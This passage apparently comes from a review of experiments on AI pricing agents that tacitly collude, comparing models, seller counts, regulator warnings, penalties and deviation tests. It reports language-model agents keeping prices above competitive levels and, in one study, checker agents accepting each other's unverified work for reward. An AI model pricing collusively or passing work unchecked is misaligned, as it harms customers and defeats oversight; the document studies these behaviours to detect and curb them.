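Most of the runs described so far pair two copies of one model with the same kind of prompt and the same information. Competing firms will often use software with different models, instructions and data, and some will leave pricing to a person. Experiments from 2026 change these conditions one at a time.

### How fast identical agents settle

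*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, by Jussi Keppo and three co-authors, starts with two copies of an open DeepSeek model in the original two-seller market. Each prompt gives the agent its unit cost, a discount factor δ of 0.95, its last pricing plan and up to 100 periods of history. A run ends after 1,000 periods, or earlier if the two prices stay within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods in a row.

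All ten runs met this condition, after 195 periods on average. The average price was 1.80, compared with a competitive price of 1.47. Two sellers who both charge 1.80 have a profit gain of about 0.91. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, one agent opened at 5.00 and then moved between 2.00 and 2.50, while the other stayed between 1.80 and 2.00. After about 75 periods, both settled at roughly 1.79.

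The 195 periods include the 100 that the rule requires, so the two prices came together after about 95. The rule doesn't require prices to be high or stable. Two short-sighted agents (δ = 0) met it after 159 periods at the competitive price, and two prices falling together would also meet it. Because the run ends once the rule is met, the experiment can't show whether 1.80 would have lasted. In Keystone's much longer runs, high prices mostly gave way to competitive ones.

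### Impatient or poorly informed sellers

Keppo and colleagues also work out what theory predicts when sellers differ. In their model, a price cut that the rival notices leads to permanent competition, and the rival notices with probability ρ. A seller prefers to keep its price high when

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N)),

where D is its profit in the period when it cuts its price, C its profit at the high price and N its competitive profit. If the rival notices every cut, this is the familiar threshold of 0.39 at the monopoly price. With the same profits, the threshold rises to 0.56 if the rival notices half the cuts and to 0.87 if it notices one in ten. Both sellers have to meet the condition, so one seller with δ = 0 rules out collusion however patient the other is.

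In the experiment, a patient agent and a short-sighted one settled at a price of 1.62 after 141 periods. Two patient agents, one of which could not see its rival's past prices, settled at 1.58 after 151 periods. Both prices are well below 1.80, as the theory suggests. They are also above 1.47, which the theory doesn't explain, at least for the first pair.

The individual runs suggest a simpler reason. In one, the patient agent held its price at about 1.65 and the short-sighted agent charged about 1.60. The most profitable one-period reply to 1.65 is about 1.55, so the short-sighted agent had no reason to cut its price to 1.47. The patient agent still earned about 0.264 per period, more than the 0.223 it would earn under competition. One seller that keeps its price high can raise both prices without threatening to retaliate.

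Much the same happened with unequal data. The agent that couldn't see its rival's prices held 1.60 throughout, and the better-informed agent settled at 1.55, close to its best reply of 1.53. The first agent could have inferred that it was being undercut, because demand in this market has no random element and a fall in sales at an unchanged price can only come from the rival, but it didn't react. According to the formula, even a rival that noticed only one price cut in 25 would deter a seller with δ = 0.95 from cutting its price, so partial data should do much less to prevent collusion than the complete lack of data on the rival's prices in this experiment.

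### The mixture matters less than the models in it

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) varied the models. Four firms compete in the same logit market, and the larger number of sellers lowers the competitive price to 1.33 and raises the monopoly price to 2.05. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four providers (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash), with reasoning switched off or set to its lowest level. Each agent saw the last 20 periods and two of its own notes of up to 40 words.

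Lee tested eleven mixes of models in a market of four firms, where all four use one model, two models split the firms evenly, or each firm uses a different one. Lee ran each mix 20 times, for 200 periods each, and measured the last 50 periods. A run counts as settled if no more than five of those periods contain a price change larger than half a cent.

| Models in the market | Average profit gain | Average price | Settled runs out of 20 |
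| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
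| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Averaged over all runs, the profit gain was 0.31 in the mixed markets and 0.40 in the single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The differences between models were far larger. Claude and Gemini markets earned most of the monopoly profit, while GPT markets had a negative profit gain because prices drifted so high that customers left.

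Opening prices explain much of this. Every Gemini firm in every run opened at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50, so four copies of either model have almost nothing to coordinate. This is probably why Claude markets settled on a single price within 10 to 15 periods. But in four of the 20 Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00, where each firm earns less than half its competitive profit. The agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

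When models are mixed, prices fall from these opening levels for about the first 30 periods, and then Gemini and Claude nearly stop changing theirs. Markets that include Gemini start at higher prices and tend to settle at higher ones. Claude starts lower, and it ends up lower still when it competes with DeepSeek, which cuts its price after nearly two-thirds of its rivals' early undercuts. In markets with one firm of each model, half the runs ended near the competitive price.

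GPT had the largest effect on stability. Only 11 of the 100 runs that included it settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. Its agents keep adjusting towards their rivals' latest prices and the rivals respond, so prices rarely settle.

Few of the comparisons between particular mixtures are reliable. After correction for testing seven mixtures, only the market with one firm of each model differed significantly from the single-model average, and only on one of the two tests. Lee collected the runs in two batches of ten on consecutive days, and the profit gain for the mixture of Gemini and GPT was 0.05 in the first batch and 0.65 in the second.

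Lee decided against stopping runs early because a pilot showed that this would miss late price changes, and more of them for some models than for others. The published runs support that decision. The ranking of Claude runs by profit gain is almost the same in periods 51 to 100 as in periods 151 to 200 (a correlation of 0.98), but for Gemini with GPT the correlation is only 0.54.

### Who gains when one agent leads prices up

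Gemini raises prices most but earns less than the models that follow it. In the markets it shared with DeepSeek, the Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek firms 1.79. At those prices a Gemini firm earns about 0.167 per period and a DeepSeek firm 0.197, compared with 0.082 each under competition. DeepSeek earns more because its slightly lower price brings more sales. Lee found the same order in every pairing, with DeepSeek first, then Claude, Gemini and GPT. Economists have long predicted that when one firm sets a high price and others follow, the followers earn more.

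The gap lasts because the leader rarely responds. After period 30, when a rival undercut a Gemini firm, that firm lowered its own price in the next period only 22 percent of the time. Claude firms did so 18 percent of the time. A single Gemini firm that cut its price from 1.85 to 1.79 would have raised its profit to about 0.187, at least until the others reacted. These high prices seem to rest more on inertia than on the threat of punishment, since undercutting usually raised profit and went unpunished.

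The agent that leads on price can also earn more than its follower. When Keppo and colleagues paired their 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion version, the agents took 458 periods to settle but reached almost the same price as two large ones, 1.78. In the run they describe, the larger agent led by keeping its price fairly steady at around 1.82 while the smaller one experimented and gradually moved towards it. The larger agent then dropped to 1.75 while the smaller stayed at 1.80, which gives the larger about 15 percent more profit. Lee's leader, by contrast, opens high and stops just above the others.

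### Other rivals and other models

Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a pretrained Q-learner, and the pairing never settled. They report a price of 1.58 when the Q-learner kept learning and 1.51 when it didn't. The first price is about as high as the 1.58 they report for unequal data. But the prices for this pairing are the lower of the two sellers' prices in period 1,000, so they understate the market price and aren't comparable with the averages for other pairs.

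The Q-learner was also a poorly trained opponent. Its exploration faded a thousand times faster than in the sessions that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely. On that schedule it would make only about 250 random picks, though its table had 3,375 entries. It had little chance to learn to punish or reward anyone, and a better-trained Q-learner might have been easier to cooperate with.

Keppo and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with GPT-5-mini, a closed model from OpenAI, in five runs each. Two patient agents settled at 2.31 after 228 periods, far above the monopoly price of 1.925. At that price the profit gain is only about 0.14, even though customers pay much more than a cartel would charge. Pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one still lowered the price, to 2.00, and unequal data lowered it to 2.09, but either price would have counted as extreme collusion in the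 DeepSeek experiment.

Two short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents instead charged 1.05, barely above cost. A seller facing a rival at 1.05 would more than triple its current profit by charging 1.33, so these agents weren't following the prompt's instruction to maximise current profit. They may have been repeating the textbook result that sellers of identical products compete the price down to cost, which doesn't hold in this market.

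### More sellers

Adding sellers slows language models in reaching high prices, but not steadily. The table shows Keppo and colleagues' results for patient copies of the same DeepSeek model. The competitive and monopoly prices come from the demand formula and depend on the number of sellers.

| Sellers | Periods until settled | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Distance from competitive to monopoly |
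| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 195 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 73 percent |
| 3 | 208 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 100 percent |
| 4 | 542 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 42 percent |
| 5 | Not within 1,000 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 26 percent |

Three sellers took only slightly longer than two and ended exactly at their monopoly price, which happens to be a round number. Four took almost three times as long. Five did not settle, but they weren't pricing competitively. Their price of 1.51, again the lowest in the final period, was about 15 percent above the competitive price for five sellers. Keppo and colleagues report only 3 percent because they compare every market with 1.47, the competitive price for two.

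Part of the delay comes from the rule itself, which requires every pair of sellers to stay within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods. With five sellers, that means ten pairs. A single agent that keeps changing its price can prevent the group from ever meeting the rule, as Lee's GPT firms would.

### Warnings and penalties

Unlike a Q-learning program, a language model can be told not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues added such an instruction, without explaining how to follow it, two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged 1.04 instead of 2.31. At 1.04, a seller earns about a tenth of the profit it would make at the competitive price, so firms would be unlikely to choose this wording. Of the pairs given the instruction, only the one with unequal data stayed close to the competitive price, at 1.44.

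Other models are less responsive. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, with sellers that chose quantities, in which a ban in the prompt didn't reduce collusion but an outside enforcement mechanism did. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested both approaches and a third on DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, using the setting that Fish and colleagues designed. The first treatment warns the agents that a regulator is watching and may penalise sustained high prices. The second reduces the profit the agent sees by a penalty that the prompt doesn't mention. The third adds another seller, which picks a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 each period, regardless of what the others charge.

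| Treatment | Average price, profit prompt | Average price, undercutting prompt | Competitive price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Penalty on profit | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.39 |

Each figure averages the last 50 of 300 periods across seven runs. With the profit prompt, all the treatments lowered prices, but prices still exceeded the competitive level in six of the seven runs with the warning and three with the penalty. With the undercutting prompt, prices were already below the competitive level, and the warning raised them slightly. Garra tests whether the two prompts differ under each treatment, but not whether a treatment differs from no treatment, so the smaller changes could be noise.

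The penalty grows with how far and for how long prices stay above 1.47. It equals a detection probability, based on the average price over the last 25 periods, times a running total in which past overcharges fade by 10 percent per period. If both sellers charge the monopoly price of 1.925 indefinitely, the detection probability settles at 0.66 and each seller's running total at about 24.7, so the penalty is 16.3 per period. That reduces each seller's profit from 33.7 to 17.4, below the competitive profit of 22.3 (sales are multiplied by 100 in this experiment).

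A smaller overcharge would still be profitable. If both sellers charged 1.65, the penalty would be only about 2, and each would keep about 27. The agents ended well below that price, at 1.51, so they didn't find the most profitable price the penalty allows. Garra found no clear sign in the agents' plans that they knew a penalty existed.

The effects lasted to the end of the 300 periods. With the warning, prices fell but stayed above the competitive level. With the penalty, they stayed near that level after an early adjustment, and with the third seller they remained below it. Garra kept each treatment in place for the whole run, so the experiment can't show whether prices would rise again once a regulator stopped watching.

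The agents' plans are weaker evidence. Garra counts 1,610 sentences about price wars without any treatment and 503 with the warning, and takes the difference as a sign that the warning reduced such thinking. But the first count appears to come from 42 runs and the second from 14, which works out to about 38 and 36 sentences per run.

### One seller that sets prices by hand

Garra's random seller brought prices down without being aggressive. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies mathematically how much one independent seller can do. In its model, N sellers offer an identical product that costs them nothing to supply, prices run from 0 to 1, and the lowest price wins every customer. All N sellers first use AI agents, whose strategies form an equilibrium of the repeated game and can keep the price at 1. Then one seller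 goes back to setting prices by hand.

They model the person as a no-regret learner, meaning someone who in the long run earns at least as much as the best single fixed price would have earned against the same rivals. The argument is easiest to follow for the seller that earned least:

1. The sellers together earn at most 1 per period, so the lowest earner gets at most 1/N.
2. Its AI strategy was part of an equilibrium, so it can't earn more by switching to manual pricing. It still gets at most 1/N.
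3. A fixed price p would have earned p in every period when all the rivals charged more than p. By the no-regret property this can't have earned more than 1/N on average, so the rivals' lowest price exceeds p in at most a share 1/(Np) of periods.
4. Adding this up over all values of p gives an average market price of at most (1 + ln N)/N.

This limit is 0.33 with ten sellers and 0.06 with 100. The result also holds, with a somewhat looser limit, for any seller that earned no more than the median. If M sellers price by hand, the limit is M/e^(M−1), regardless of which sellers they are or what the remaining agents do. That limit is 0.74 for two sellers, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five.

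These limits are the highest prices that could survive, not forecasts. Many equilibria would collapse to a price near zero as soon as one person undercut. But the limits guarantee little in small markets. With two sellers the limit is 0.85, so a single person might barely lower the price. The limits also apply to averages over very long runs and don't measure how quickly prices fall.

The second step depends on the AI agents keeping the strategies they chose before anyone switched. Collina and colleagues prove that if the agents can recognise the human seller and settle on new strategies, the price can stay close to 1 however many sellers there are. Language models may be closer to this case, since they read their rivals' recent prices before every decision. The theoretical model also assumes identical products, unlike the logit market.

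### What keeps collusion going once it has formed

Garra applied treatments from the start of each run, but Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, intervened only after collusion had formed. The agents in Cahyono's study check each other's work in pairs rather than sell goods. They work under a rule they can't satisfy, and a reward favours accepting the work anyway. Collusion here means accepting each other's work without verifying it. Cahyono saved 45 histories of pairs that were already colluding and resumed them under different conditions, in 1,325 runs with three models.

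Pairs still accepted unverified work in 56, 100 and 97 percent of episodes after being told that the reward had stopped, presumably one figure for each model. A penalty had no significant effect either. Garra's penalty did lower prices, but it applied while the agents were still working out what to charge.

Replacing one agent in a colluding pair ended the collusion because the newcomer didn't take part, but the remaining agent behaved as before. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners did much the same in new pairs. These agents kept their past in the text they read, as a Q-learner does in its table. When Cahyono wiped that text, collusion ended in every saved history, but it often continued when the agents kept part of their memory.

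If sellers behave the same way, shortening an agent's history would not be enough to lower prices. Lee's pricing agents see only the last 20 periods, so by period 51 they no longer see any of the first 30, when most of the price movement happens. The short notes they write may preserve some information from those periods, but 20 rows of the same price may be enough on their own for a Gemini or Claude agent to charge it again.

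Removing the original cause did work. Once Cahyono repaired the checking process so that agents could follow the rule, former colluders immediately rejected faulty work as reliably as new agents did. In a pricing market, the cause is the extra profit from high prices, so the nearest equivalent to a repair would be to change what those prices earn. Garra's penalty does this, but nobody in these studies has applied it to sellers whose high prices had already settled.

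## How can collusion be told apart from prices that are merely high?

Lee's Gemini firms and the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues both kept prices high, but the Gemini firms mostly ignored rivals that undercut them, while the Q-learning programs reacted to nearly every price cut. The two markets look alike to an outside observer as long as no firm cuts its price.

In a simulation, the experimenter can make a seller cut its price and watch what follows. Calvano and colleagues suggest that agencies and courts could do the same with real software by subpoenaing a firm's pricing program and testing it in a simulated copy of its market. They point out that nobody could test human managers this way.

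### Forcing a price cut

The deviation test has five steps:

1. Let the session run until both strategies have settled.
2. Start from the prices that the two programs usually charge.
3. Override one program for a single period and make it charge the price that earns the most in that period against the rival's usual price. The rival can't see the cut yet, so it charges its usual price.
4. From the next period on, let both programs choose their own prices again.
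5. Add up the cheater's discounted profits and compare them with what it would have earned without the cut.

Calvano and colleagues ran this test on all 1,000 sessions of the experiment they studied most closely. When prices cycled, they repeated the test from every point in the cycle and averaged the results. They also tried every other possible price cut. The table shows what happened when the programs usually charged 1.78, the most common price. The third column, calculated from the demand formula, gives the price that would earn the rival the most in one period if the cheater repeated its cut.

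| Forced price | Rival's next price | Rival's best one-period reply | Cheater's next price | Cuts that did not pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.43 | about 1.54 | 1.45 | 1.56 | 99 percent |
| 1.51 | about 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 98 percent |
| 1.58 | about 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.55 | 96 percent |
| 1.66 | about 1.54 | 1.55 | 1.58 | 98 percent |
| 1.74 | about 1.54 | 1.59 | 1.55 | 98 percent |

The rival cut its price by about 13 percent regardless of the size of the forced cut. A seller that cared only about the current period would have responded more to a deep cut than to a shallow one. After a small forced cut, the cheater also lowered its price further, even though its rival's last price was still 1.78. Calvano and colleagues take this as a sign that the cheater anticipated the punishment.

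Prices then climbed back, usually within 5 to 7 periods, and the cut reduced the discounted profit of the agent that made it by 3 to 4 percent on average. The article reports that the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. The online appendix by Calvano and colleagues gives 94 percent for the same settings, and a replication by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of 1,024 pairs.

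### One cut in numbers

Suppose both programs charge 1.78 and each earns 0.322 per period. The experimenter forces one of them to cut its price to 1.62, its most profitable price on the grid for that period. Both charge 1.54 in the next period, and then each raises its price by one grid step per period. This recovery path is simplified, but it fits the reported length of the punishment.

| Period | Cheater's price | Rival's price | Cheater's profit | Discounted gain or loss |
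| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.78 | 0.354 | +0.031 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0.252 | −0.067 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.266 | −0.051 |
| 4 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 0.280 | −0.036 |
| 5 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 0.293 | −0.024 |
| 6 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 0.304 | −0.014 |
| 7 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 0.314 | −0.006 |
| 8 onwards | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.322 | 0 |

The cheater gains 0.031 and then loses 0.199, for a net loss of about 0.17. The loss in the first period of punishment alone exceeds the gain. Without the price cut, the cheater's discounted profits would have been 0.322/(1 − 0.95), or 6.45, so the cut reduces them by 2.6 percent.

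This punishment is milder than the ones in economics textbooks, and none of the programs punished a price cut forever. Calvano and colleagues compare the pattern with the "stick-and-carrot" strategies that the economist Dilip Abreu described in 1986, in which a short, harsh price war ends with a return to cooperation. The programs' price war is less harsh, since prices stay above the competitive level, and cooperation returns gradually.

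### High prices that fail the test, and some that pass

The same appendix repeats the test in markets where learning is harder.

| Variation | Profit gain | Cuts that did not pay | Rival's first price cut | Length of punishment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.85 | 94 percent | 13 percent | 5.7 periods |
| Three sellers | 0.64 | 88 percent | 8 percent | 11.7 periods |
| Memory of two periods | 0.57 | 44 percent | 3 percent | 24.0 periods |
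| One seller joins and leaves at random | 0.58 | 43 percent | 0.6 percent | 9.6 periods |
| High starting entries, no random picks | 0.98 | 95 percent | 12 percent | 9.6 periods |

In the third and fourth rows, prices are well above the competitive level, but a price cut would be profitable in more than half of the cases. A study that reported only the profit gain would call both markets collusive.

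The programs in the last row pass the test as well as the baseline programs do. But in the later experiments by Calvano's group, high starting entries produced high prices even among programs too short-sighted for punishment to deter. So a program can punish price cuts even if something else raised its prices.

Other learning algorithms give mixed results. In Frick's tests of neural-network programs, every run where a price cut was unprofitable showed a punishment pattern, although its harshness varied. About 20 percent of the runs where the cut was profitable also showed punishment, but it was too weak to deter the cut and didn't get stronger with more learning. In *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), only 2 of 50 experiments showed a sharp price fall that looked like punishment. In the others, the agents did not adjust their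 prices when a competitor changed its own.

### Is each strategy a best reply?

The deviation test checks one price cut that lasts one period. A companion test checks whether a program could do better by changing its strategy. Once the rival's final strategy is fixed, the researchers know how the rival would respond to every pair of prices. They can then calculate the long-run value of each price in each situation instead of relying on the program's own estimates. The program passes if it chooses the best price each time.

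If both programs choose best replies in the situations that keep recurring, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. About half of the sessions passed this test. Very few passed a stricter test, subgame perfection, which requires best replies in all 225 situations, including those that arise only after a price cut. The stricter test matters because a threat to punish a price cut is credible only if carrying it out would be in the punisher's own interest. Across the settings in the appendix to Calvano and colleagues, both programs played best replies in only about 5 to 30 percent of situations.

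Luo and colleagues likewise found no evidence of credible threats among their trained pairs, and suggest that realistic collusion may not need them. But a program that fails the strict test may still punish, since it fails even if its reply is only slightly wrong in a situation that almost never occurs.

### Does the rival punish cheating, or any change?

Prices that fall and recover after a forced cut may simply be returning to a resting point, which would not be a sign of punishment. Calvano and colleagues answer this objection with small cuts, such as the one from 1.78 to 1.74, after which both programs dropped their prices to about 1.55. They argue that a system returning to its resting point should move back up from 1.74, whereas a punishment would have to push prices further down.

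Epivent and Lambin tested the objection by forcing a program to raise its price instead of cutting it, and the same price war followed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the experiment by forcing one program up to the monopoly price. This helps the rival, whose profit in that period rises from 0.322 to about 0.40 if both had been charging 1.78. But in 960 of 1,024 pairs the rival then cut its price, to about 1.51 on average.

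This makes it harder to read the price cut as a response to cheating, but it doesn't rule out a genuine punishment strategy. In den Boer and colleagues' two-price market, the forgiving strategy charges the low price whenever the two sellers' last prices differed, whichever seller changed its price, and it can still be an equilibrium. Epivent and Lambin accept that an equilibrium could contain such a rule, but say nobody has documented human cartels behaving this way.

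Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also explain why prices return. Once learning stops, any market must settle into constant prices or a cycle, and in 914 of their 1,024 pairs all 225 starting points led to the same outcome. In those markets prices return after any disturbance. To see how much of this comes from learning, the researchers ran the test on pairs of programs with randomly filled tables.

| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
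| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests in which prices returned after a forced cut | 99.2 percent | 70.4 percent |
| Average time to return | 5.1 periods | 14.1 periods |
| Number of final prices or cycles a pair could end in | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Situations leading to the most common one | 99.3 percent | 77.5 percent |

Even random tables bring prices back most of the time after a price cut, so a return by itself is weak evidence of a learned strategy. Training makes the return faster and more reliable. The size of the initial drop also matters. Trained rivals drop their price to about 1.54, well below the 1.70 that random choices from the price grid would average.

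The table is large enough to hold a clear punishment rule. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two such rules by hand, one that punished for as long as the rival undercut and one that punished forever, and both worked as intended. The trained programs had no such clear rule. Their responses to the rival's last price correlated only weakly with the most profitable one-period response (average rank correlation 0.18).

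### Cuts that would pay

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated the most profitable plan against each program's final strategy, allowing the cheater to change its price in every later period. This raised discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already playing their best possible strategy, and both programs were doing so in only one pair.

This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who found an average loss of 0.2 percent from not playing a best reply and concluded that even a very smart opponent could hardly exploit the programs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two groups measured different things, and that the 0.2 percent is the gain from changing one price and then returning to the old strategy. Calvano's group describes solving a set of linear equations, which fits this reading because the equations are linear only if the program's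 later choices are fixed.

The difference matters because a program can be right to avoid a single price cut and still miss a better plan. In the 1.78 example, that cut loses money partly because the cheater then follows its old strategy through the price war. A cheater that knew the rival's whole table could choose a different price in each period of the war.

Some of these plans must involve more than constant undercutting. If a rival stayed at 1.78 forever, charging 1.62 every period would raise profit by only 9.7 percent. To gain more, the cheater has to get the rival to charge more than 1.78 at least some of the time, presumably by exploiting situations where the rival's table is poorly trained. A real competitor wouldn't know that table, and a rival that kept learning would change its responses once it started losing money.

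The size of the gap is also uncertain. Training runs in the main sample lasted a fixed two million periods, restarting from random prices every 10,000 periods. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 percent. Five pairs are too few to establish the size of the gap, but the gain was still far above 0.2 percent.

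The conclusion that high prices last because the programs never try profitable price cuts goes further than the evidence. The programs' responses do deter the simplest kind of cheating, which a manager considering a price cut for a day or two would probably try first. But the high prices are not an equilibrium in the full sense, since a rival with enough time to experiment could profit from undercutting them.

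### Deterrence without a threat

Den Boer and colleagues showed that strategies that never punish can also produce the expected pattern, in which the rival cuts its price, prices recover and the deviation is unprofitable. In one example from the shared duopoly, seller A always charges 1.64, and seller B always charges the price that would earn it the most this period if A repeated its last price. B therefore charges 1.55. A earns 0.237 and B earns 0.295, both more than the 0.223 each would earn under competition.

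Now force A to cut its price to 1.50 for one period:

1. A earns 0.254, a gain of 0.017.
2. B sees the lower price and drops to 1.49, its best reply to 1.50.
3. A is back at 1.64 and is heavily undercut. It earns 0.207, a discounted loss of 0.028.
4. B sees 1.64 again and returns to 1.55.

A lost more from the price cut than it gained, and prices recovered. Forcing B to cut its price wouldn't raise B's profit either, because B is already charging its most profitable price. The pair passes the deviation test, but neither seller is trying to discipline the other, and B is only competing for this period's profit.

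Some economics papers count such cases as collusion anyway. Luo and colleagues cite work finding that collusive equilibria can arise without explicit threats. That work appears to be *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025), by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and three co-authors, in which one firm commits to its strategy first and the other responds, as B responds to A here. These prices would count as collusion under the looser definition but not under Harrington's.

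The dispute matters most for remedies. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that if a high price depends on two particular programs having trained together, replacing or retraining one of them would disrupt it, at least until the programs learned to coordinate again. Banning retaliation would have no effect on a pair like A and B.

### Testing agents that have no table

A language model has no table of responses to inspect, and its price can vary even when it reads the same prompt twice. Experimenters can still force a price cut, because they can reset a run to any period and change what the agent reads. But the cut would stay in a 100-period price history long after a Q-learning program with one period of memory had lost all record of it. The notes of the agent forced to cut its price would also describe a plan it hadn't followed.

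Fish and colleagues used two other methods. The first is their regression on periods 101 to 300, which relates an agent's price to its rival's last price as well as its own:

price now = the agent's usual level in that run + γ × own last price + λ × rival's last price

A positive λ means an agent tends to charge less after its rival has charged less, and more after its rival has charged more. Fish and colleagues say that this is consistent with a reward-punishment scheme, and that a positive γ makes the rewards and punishments last for several periods.

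| | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own last price (γ) | 0.484 | 0.280 |
| Rival's last price (λ) | 0.103 | 0.022 |
| Standard error of λ | 0.046 | 0.013 |

The agents with the profit prompt charged more and responded more strongly to their rivals, but the response is small. If a rival cut its price from 1.78 to 1.62, an agent with the profit prompt would typically lower its own by 0.016 in the next period, whereas a Q-learning program would lower its price by about 0.24.

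Such a small response wouldn't deter a cut. The cheater would gain 0.031 in the first period, as before. If it then returned to 1.78, the rival's slightly lower prices would cost it about 0.015 in total, so the cut would be profitable. With the undercutting prompt, the cost would be only about 0.002. These estimates are averages over mostly small price movements, and agents may react much more sharply to a deep cut.

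A positive λ doesn't distinguish punishment from ordinary competition either. In this market, a seller that charged its best reply to the rival's last price would lower its price by about 0.04 for every 0.10 its rival cut, so its λ would be around 0.4, four times the λ of the agents given the profit prompt.

### Replacing an agent's reasoning

The second method tests whether agents set prices to avoid a price war. Fish and colleagues split the agents' written plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of those, 221 were measured as closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and about 60 percent of the 221 came from agents with the profit prompt.

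Agents may write such sentences without acting on them, so the researchers tested the effect directly:

1. They chose three sentences that warned against price wars. One advised the agent to avoid drastic price drops.
2. They reset each of the 42 runs to a point just before one of periods 2 to 13.
3. They replaced one agent's plan with one of the sentences and erased its file of insights, so that nothing there could contradict the new plan.
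4. They let the agent set a price and compared it with the price it had charged in the original run.

They did this for all 3,024 combinations of run, agent, period and sentence, then did the same with four sentences about undercutting the rival.

| Text put in the agent's plan | Average change in price | Agents with the profit prompt | Agents with the undercutting prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
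| Avoid a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the rival | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |

Each kind of text had more effect on the agents whose prompt pushed in the opposite direction. Fish and colleagues take the smaller rise among agents with the profit prompt as a sign that they were already inclined to avoid price wars, even when their plans didn't say so.

The comparison has no control in which a neutral sentence replaces the plan, so erasing the agent's notes could have moved the price by itself. But the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions, so their content must have mattered. The effect is modest, since a rise of 0.039 is about 9 percent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The experiment also measures only the next price the agent sets.

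The two methods also test different parts of tacit collusion. Replacing the plan shows that an agent charges more when its plan includes concerns about a price war. The regression shows that its rival responds very little to a price cut. An agent could therefore keep its price high to avoid a punishment that would never come. If an agent tried a lower price, it could discover that undercutting is profitable, and the high prices might then break down.

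### Testing before strategies have settled

Calvano and colleagues ran the deviation test only on final strategies. When run earlier, the test can produce very different results for programs that have learned equally little about punishment.

At the start of a session, 1.58 has the highest value in every row of a Q-learning program's table because it is the best price against a rival that picks at random. Two such programs would charge 1.58 if they stopped exploring, which is above the competitive price. If the experimenter forces one of them down to 1.51, the rival stays at 1.58 and the cut slightly raises the first program's profit. The test correctly shows high prices and no punishment.

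Suppose both programs have learned to charge 1.78 whenever they have both just charged it, but every other row still holds its starting values. If one is forced down to 1.62, both will charge 1.58 in the next period and forever after. Each then earns 0.266 per period instead of 0.322, so the cut costs the cheater about 16 percent of its discounted profit. On the test, this would look like a severe and lasting punishment, although neither program has learned how to respond to a price cut. Checking whether prices recover would expose this case, because they never do.

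Freezing the programs can also make deterrence look stronger than it is in the running market. With the slow exploration schedule, a program still picks at random 67 percent of the time after 100,000 periods. Even if its table contained the full punishment, the program would carry it out in the next period only one time in three. In the worked example, the expected loss in that period would fall from 0.067 to about 0.022, less than the 0.031 gained from the price cut. Later losses would shrink even more, because a random pick by either program can interrupt the price war.

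While prices are still near the competitive level, an unprofitable price cut is weak evidence of punishment, because the cut would gain almost nothing even if rivals did not respond.

Timing matters for the evidence on language models too. Fish and colleagues replaced agents' plans only in periods 2 to 13, when the agents were still trying out prices, and ran the regression only on periods after 100. The replacements show that agents start with some fear of price wars, and the regression shows that they respond weakly to each other later. Neither shows whether the fear fades as an agent gathers evidence about its rival, which would determine how long high prices last.

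## How long must an evaluation run to find collusion?

The tests in the previous section work best on agents whose behaviour has settled, so a tester has to decide how long to let the agents run first. A session that ends before prices rise shows only that collusion had not appeared by then. How informative this result is depends on how long collusion usually takes, how much that time varies between runs, and how many runs the tester does.

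### The chance of seeing collusion in time

Two copies of a DeepSeek model took 195 rounds on average to settle at a high price in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues. As an illustration, suppose the time to collusion follows an exponential distribution with that mean. This is how waiting times behave when an event is equally likely to happen in every round. The share of runs that have reached collusion by round t is then

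1 − e^(−t/195).

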